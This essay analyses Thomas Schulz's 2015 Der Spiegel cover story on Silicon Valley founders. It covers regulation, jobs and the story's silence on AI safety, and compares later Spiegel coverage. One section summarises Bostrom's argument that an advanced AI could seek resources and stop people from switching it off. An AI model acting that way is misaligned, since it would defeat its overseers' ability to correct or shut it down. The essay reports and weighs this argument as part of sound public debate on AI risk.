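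Sebastian Thrun defends Uber's method. "Rules are made to cement existing structures," he tells Schulz. "We are trying to circumvent them." He thinks it lucky that Kalanick moved so fast, because even slightly slower he wouldn't have had a chance, given "all the laws he is breaking". Thrun is unusually frank about the strategy, which worked in Portland, where the city let Uber back in legally in April 2015. Schulz's only comment is that politicians are the great enemy in this worldview.

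Thrun's more serious complaint is about jurisdiction. "Everything is happening globally, but laws are local," he says. "That no longer fits." This is a fair description of a search engine, but a taxi ride happens in one city, and it is hard to see why that city shouldn't make the rules for it. Two weeks after the cover story, a Frankfurt court banned UberPop nationwide because it used private drivers without a passenger-transport licence. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that Uber was providing a transport service, which left member states free to regulate it as one.

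Local law could also apply to search engines. In May 2014, ten months before *Tomorrowland*, the same European court ruled in a Spanish case that Google must, on request, remove certain links from the results for a person's name. Schulz could have put that case to Thrun, but he doesn't mention it.

Thiel would rather avoid the law altogether. He gave half a million dollars to the Seasteading Institute, which plans experimental communities on the ocean. Schulz quotes his 2009 essay "The Education of a Libertarian" on the "deadly race between politics and technology", but leaves out its most notorious sentence, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." German readers worried about unaccountable power would have learned more from that sentence than from Schulz's description of the Darth Vader statue in Thiel's foyer.

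### A political answer without a law

Schulz concludes in the last paragraphs that the dialogue about the future must be "led politically and no longer just technologically". But he calls the political class, which would have to lead it, "often overstrained and reactionary", and earlier he writes that policymakers seem undecided whether to create a framework or stand aside. He also thinks the fight is unequal, because the companies want only to conquer one market after another, while politicians are trying to protect people from the companies and jobs from the change.

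Schulz does not propose any law or remedy, such as breaking up companies, licensing them or limiting what they may collect. His charge of indecision was also unfair to Brussels, because the EU was pursuing the case against Google and negotiating a new data protection law, which the Commission had proposed in 2012.

That law, the General Data Protection Regulation, has applied since May 2018, including to companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people inside it. The Digital Markets Act has bound the largest platforms, including Google, Apple and Meta, since March 2024. It forbids them to rank their own services above those of rivals, or to combine personal data from different services without consent. Schulz had hoped for regulation before a digital monopoly formed, and both laws came too late for that. The AI Act came at an earlier stage in its technology's development. It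 entered into force in August 2024, its bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed to loosen parts of the data protection regulation and to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, from August 2026 to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

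Schulz's later texts are a little more specific. In the introduction to *Zukunftsmedizin*, he argues that the speed of change is a reason to start early. People had 20 years to discuss stem-cell therapies because the technology developed so slowly, but if one year now brings what used to take ten, they can't wait and see. The future can be shaped only now, he writes, before a few people shape it again. According to its subtitle, the closing chapter explains why Germany isn't prepared for the health revolution and what it should do.

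In the 2025 interview with NIM Insights, Schulz says that legislation must keep pace with AI, or gaps will appear that harm patients. Manufacturers must have devices with a medical purpose certified, as Apple did with the heart monitoring on its watch. Schulz wants "even more of these regulated approval procedures" to give users confidence, though he still names no statute. Ten years earlier, Thiel had told him that heavy regulation was the reason medicine advanced so slowly.

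## How much attention did he give to safety compared with work and society?

In his 2015 cover story, Schulz wrote little about jobs and nothing about the risk that people might lose control of AI. The word "safety" occurs once, as a benefit of AI, when Thrun says he wants to make traffic safer. The article does not mention the possibility that AI itself might be unsafe.

### Counting the paragraphs

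The English version has 122 paragraphs, not counting headings, captions and the introductory lines under the title. In the table, each paragraph counts once, under the concern that takes up most of it. Paragraphs about founders complaining about laws, or about cities trying to enforce them, go under "power and rules". Biography, scenes and business methods go under "other".

| Main concern | Paragraphs | Share |
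|---|---|---|
| Power and rules | 47 | 39% |
| Benefits and progress | 31 | 25% |
| Privacy and freedom | 3 | 2% |
| Jobs | 2 | 2% |
| Loss of control or extinction | 0 | 0% |
| Other | 39 | 32% |

Another reader would categorize some paragraphs differently, mostly between power and benefits, because Schulz often describes a founder's ambition and his contempt for regulation together. The smaller counts are more reliable. Both paragraphs on jobs are in Thrun's portrait, and all three on privacy and freedom are in the passage about Dave Eggers' novel. Jobs also come up in passing elsewhere, as when Uber drivers protested about poor pay and Travis Kalanick predicted that computers would soon replace them anyway.

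The count for safety is zero however the paragraphs are sorted, because no sentence in the article describes a machine acting against its makers' intentions. When Thiel speaks of a "deadly race", the danger he has in mind is politics. In Eggers' novel, people lose their freedom to a company whose technology works as intended. The article presents Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 as a reason for optimism.

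One reason for the zero is that the article is only partly about AI. Schulz uses the term in three paragraphs, to say that engineers are chasing its "holy grail", that Thrun directs an AI laboratory at Stanford, and that Google Glass is an example of AI. But intelligent machines are also central to Kurzweil's singularity and Thrun's car, and in those passages Schulz covers how they might help people and what they might do to jobs.

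The introduction to his 2018 book, *Zukunftsmedizin*, has similar proportions. By the same rule, none of its first 42 paragraphs is mainly about loss of control. In one, Schulz asks whether machines will partly replace doctors, and he ends another with his question about trading data for health. He comes closest to discussing loss of control in his half-sentence on the superior power of machines, but he doesn't name anyone who warns of it or explain what they fear.

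Gene editing worries Schulz much more than AI does. He asks how far it is from there to designer babies and eugenics, and he insists that talk of a new kind of human being is "keine rhetorische Zuspitzung" ("not a rhetorical exaggeration"). So he is willing to tell general readers that a technology might permanently change humanity, but he says this about biotechnology rather than AI.

Two texts are too few to show that he never wrote about losing control of AI. His Google book, also from 2015, would have been an obvious place to discuss it, because Google had bought the London AI company DeepMind in January 2014 and had reportedly agreed, as part of the deal, to set up an ethics board for the technology.

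### One person for a hundred

The article's strongest claim about work comes from Thrun, who tells Schulz that one person "in the correct system" is now as efficient as 100 people were a short time ago. Thrun thinks software will take over more and more jobs and that the process is irreversible. He doesn't think machines will ever replace everyone, but he expects them to make enough people redundant that societies should start rethinking how they study, work and organise their governments.

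Schulz doesn't ask Thrun for an example of a hundredfold gain. There were some, such as WhatsApp, a messaging service with 55 employees and about 450 million users when Facebook agreed to buy it in 2014. But across the American economy, output per hour was growing by only about one percent a year. If a hundredfold gain had spread beyond a few software companies, it would have been the most important fact in the article. Schulz had already told readers that the great transformation wasn't about software replacing jobs, and he doesn't revisit that judgement after hearing Thrun.

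Thrun's remedy is lifelong learning that everyone can afford. His company, Udacity, sold online courses, employed 120 people and hoped one day to produce 1,000 graduates a day. Schulz reports this but doesn't point out that Thrun was selling retraining while predicting redundancies. He also doesn't mention that Thrun had told the magazine Fast Company in 2013 that Udacity had "a lousy product", when very few students were finishing its courses.

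Education is also only a partial answer to job losses. A course can help someone compete for the jobs that remain, but it doesn't create more of them. If software removes jobs faster than new ones appear, societies need to address income as well as education. Thrun comes close to this point when he says that governments may have to change, but Schulz doesn't ask him how.

Better evidence on jobs was available. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne had estimated that 47 percent of American employment was at high risk of automation. A year after the cover story, Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education published a journal issue on digital work (bpb, 2016). In it, the economists Ulf Rinne and Klaus Zimmermann expected considerable change in occupations and forms of employment, but no "end of work". The historian Martina Heßler pointed out that people had made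 much the same arguments about automation from the 1950s to the 1980s, and that some of these arguments went back to the 18th century.

Heßler's history is a good reason to be wary of Thrun's certainty, but it doesn't prove him wrong, because earlier machines couldn't learn. By 2017 the German debate about work was large enough that researchers were studying the debate itself. That year the Otto Brenner Foundation, which is close to the metalworkers' union IG Metall, published *Die Zukunft der Arbeit als öffentliches Thema* ("The Future of Work as a Public Issue"), a study by Arlt, Kempe and Osterberg.

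Later evidence supports a much narrower version of Thrun's forecast. In 2025 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in American payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to other work since late 2022. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations had held steady. This is a problem for the retraining plan, because someone who had just finished an online course would be applying for the kind of entry-level job that seems to be disappearing.

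### What a reporter could have known by March 2015

The safety debate had reached general readers well before Schulz's article. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published "Superintelligence" in the summer of 2014, and Suhrkamp brought out a German translation the same year. Bostrom argues that a machine might become good enough at AI research to improve itself, and could then quickly overtake humans. Its goals would not necessarily match theirs, because intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. Whatever it wanted, it would probably have reasons to acquire resources and stop people from switching it off, since both would help it succeed. Bostrom concludes that people must work out how to control such a machine before they build it.

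Every step of that argument is open to dispute. Critics have doubted that self-improvement would be fast, or that such a capable system would keep pursuing a foolish goal. Schulz could have reported both the argument and these objections in a few paragraphs.

AI safety was also in the news. In December 2014 Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter that called for research to make AI robust and beneficial and included the line "Our AI systems must do what we want them to do." The signatories included Elon Musk, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis and Peter Norvig, a research director at Google. The research agenda attached to the letter covered unemployment, privacy and autonomous weapons as well as long-term control, so a reporter interested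 in work and society could have found all these topics in one document.

Diplomats were also discussing one part of the problem, autonomous weapons that can select and attack targets without a human deciding each case. *Forget the "killing machine"* (2026), a blog post from Berlin's Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), traces the United Nations talks on these weapons back to 2014.

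Adriano Mannino, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and several colleagues published the main German-language contribution, "Künstliche Intelligenz: Chancen und Risiken" ("Artificial Intelligence: Opportunities and Risks"), in late 2015. That was too late for the cover story but in time for the 2018 book.

Schulz could have asked two of the four men in his article about this risk, since both had already taken part in the debate over it. Kurzweil had replied to Hawking in Time magazine in December 2014, under the headline "Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence". He accepted that AI could be dangerous and pointed to the guidelines that biologists had agreed at Asilomar, California, in 1975 as a model for keeping a new technology safe. Thiel had for years been a leading donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky that worked on the risk.

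### Why he may have left it out

Schulz has given no reason for the omission, so any explanation is an inference, but the most likely one is his beat. Seoul Speakers describes his reporting as an analysis of the leading internet and technology companies and the digital revolution's effects on society, politics and culture. The 47 paragraphs on power and rules fit well with that focus and with his background on Wall Street. Loss of control is a different problem, because it could arise even in a company that had decent owners and obeyed every law.

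His choice of sources probably reinforced this. He met founders and investors, and for the 2018 book he added doctors, biotechnology experts and ethicists, but nobody on his list of interviewees is described as having studied the risks of advanced AI. Thrun, who knew the most about AI of the four men in the cover story, was impatient with such fears. In June 2016 he and Eric Schmidt wrote an article for Fortune called "Let's Stop Freaking Out About Artificial Intelligence". Still, it's hard to blame only the sources, because Schulz also talked to Kurzweil and Thiel, who knew the argument that advanced AI could be dangerous.

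Schulz would have found fewer experts to call in Germany. *Uncontrollable AI as an existential risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the field as a niche with a few dozen researchers outside the AI companies, and says academics in the EU apparently ignored the topic completely. That last claim is too sweeping for 2015, when Britain was still in the EU and Bostrom was working at Oxford. In any case, Schulz was based in San Francisco, a short drive from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley.

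German readers may also have had other worries, but this explains Schulz's emphasis less than it seems to, because he was quite willing to tell his readers that they were worrying about the wrong thing. In his 2016 essay, Schwägerl argued that people had to understand AI as a factor in political power, and he worried about closer ties between Google and the Pentagon after Schmidt became chair of a defence advisory board. Surveillance and corporate power were easier subjects for readers who had followed the Snowden affair.

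A week before the cover story, DeepMind published a paper in Nature on a program that had learned to play dozens of Atari games. The program was impressive but posed no danger. Many researchers thought the long-term danger too remote to deserve attention. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said that month that he didn't worry about evil AI for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. A business reporter could reasonably have agreed with Ng.

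This defence is weak because Schulz wrote about more than the AI of 2015. He gave Kurzweil 18 paragraphs, built around the forecast that computers would surpass people at everything within 14 years. Anyone who thinks that forecast worth reporting has a reason to ask whether people could still correct such machines. Schulz didn't ask this, though he did ask what the machines might do for medicine.

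### Der Spiegel without Schulz

The magazine later gave these dangers much more space. In May 2023 it ran a column on AI headlined "Es rollt ein Tsunami auf uns zu" ("A tsunami is rolling towards us"), which appears on the programmer Willison's link blog (2023, *8th May 2023*). At the end of February 2026, its cover story on AI was titled "Tödliche Intelligenz" ("Deadly Intelligence"). The writers, whom HIIG names as Book, Pfister and Rosenbach, compared the rise of AI with the invention of the atomic bomb and reported AI pioneers' warnings that humanity must rein in the machines while it still can.

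According to HIIG, the cover story also said that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity at 25 percent, and that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts it at 10 to 20 percent. But when Amodei most famously gave that figure, at an Axios event in September 2025, he was describing the chance that things go "really, really badly", which includes disasters short of extinction. HIIG is right that nobody can check such numbers scientifically, but they do show that people who know the technology well take the danger seriously.

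HIIG's larger complaint is that the "killing machine" hides the people responsible and the harm that automated systems already do, such as reproducing discrimination in lending or setting workers' shifts by criteria the workers never see. The 2026 cover showed a robot's head, half human and half metal skull, whereas the 2015 cover showed five company bosses. Schulz's approach has an advantage here, because his readers knew whom to hold to account. HIIG also argues that machines have no intentions and do not simply act. Even if that is true, the risk remains, because a system's owners may be responsible for it but unable to stop it.

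Other coverage was similar. Schlak's July 2026 article on self-improving software discusses the first step in Bostrom's argument and raises the possibility that AI could surpass humans intellectually within a short time. Computer scientist Stuart Russell told Der Spiegel that humanity was rapidly losing control of the technology and that ignoring the warning signs was insane, according to osna.fm's *AI Apocalypse Warning*. Two more Spiegel titles from 2026, "Reckless, Suicidal Race" and "Amodei vs. Altman", have no confirmed byline, so they cannot be used as evidence of Schulz's views.

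Schulz's own work moved towards medicine in these years. When he called for more approval procedures in his 2025 interview with NIM Insights, he meant certification for medical products, not control over advanced AI. It is unknown whether he now shares his colleagues' fear of machines that nobody can correct.
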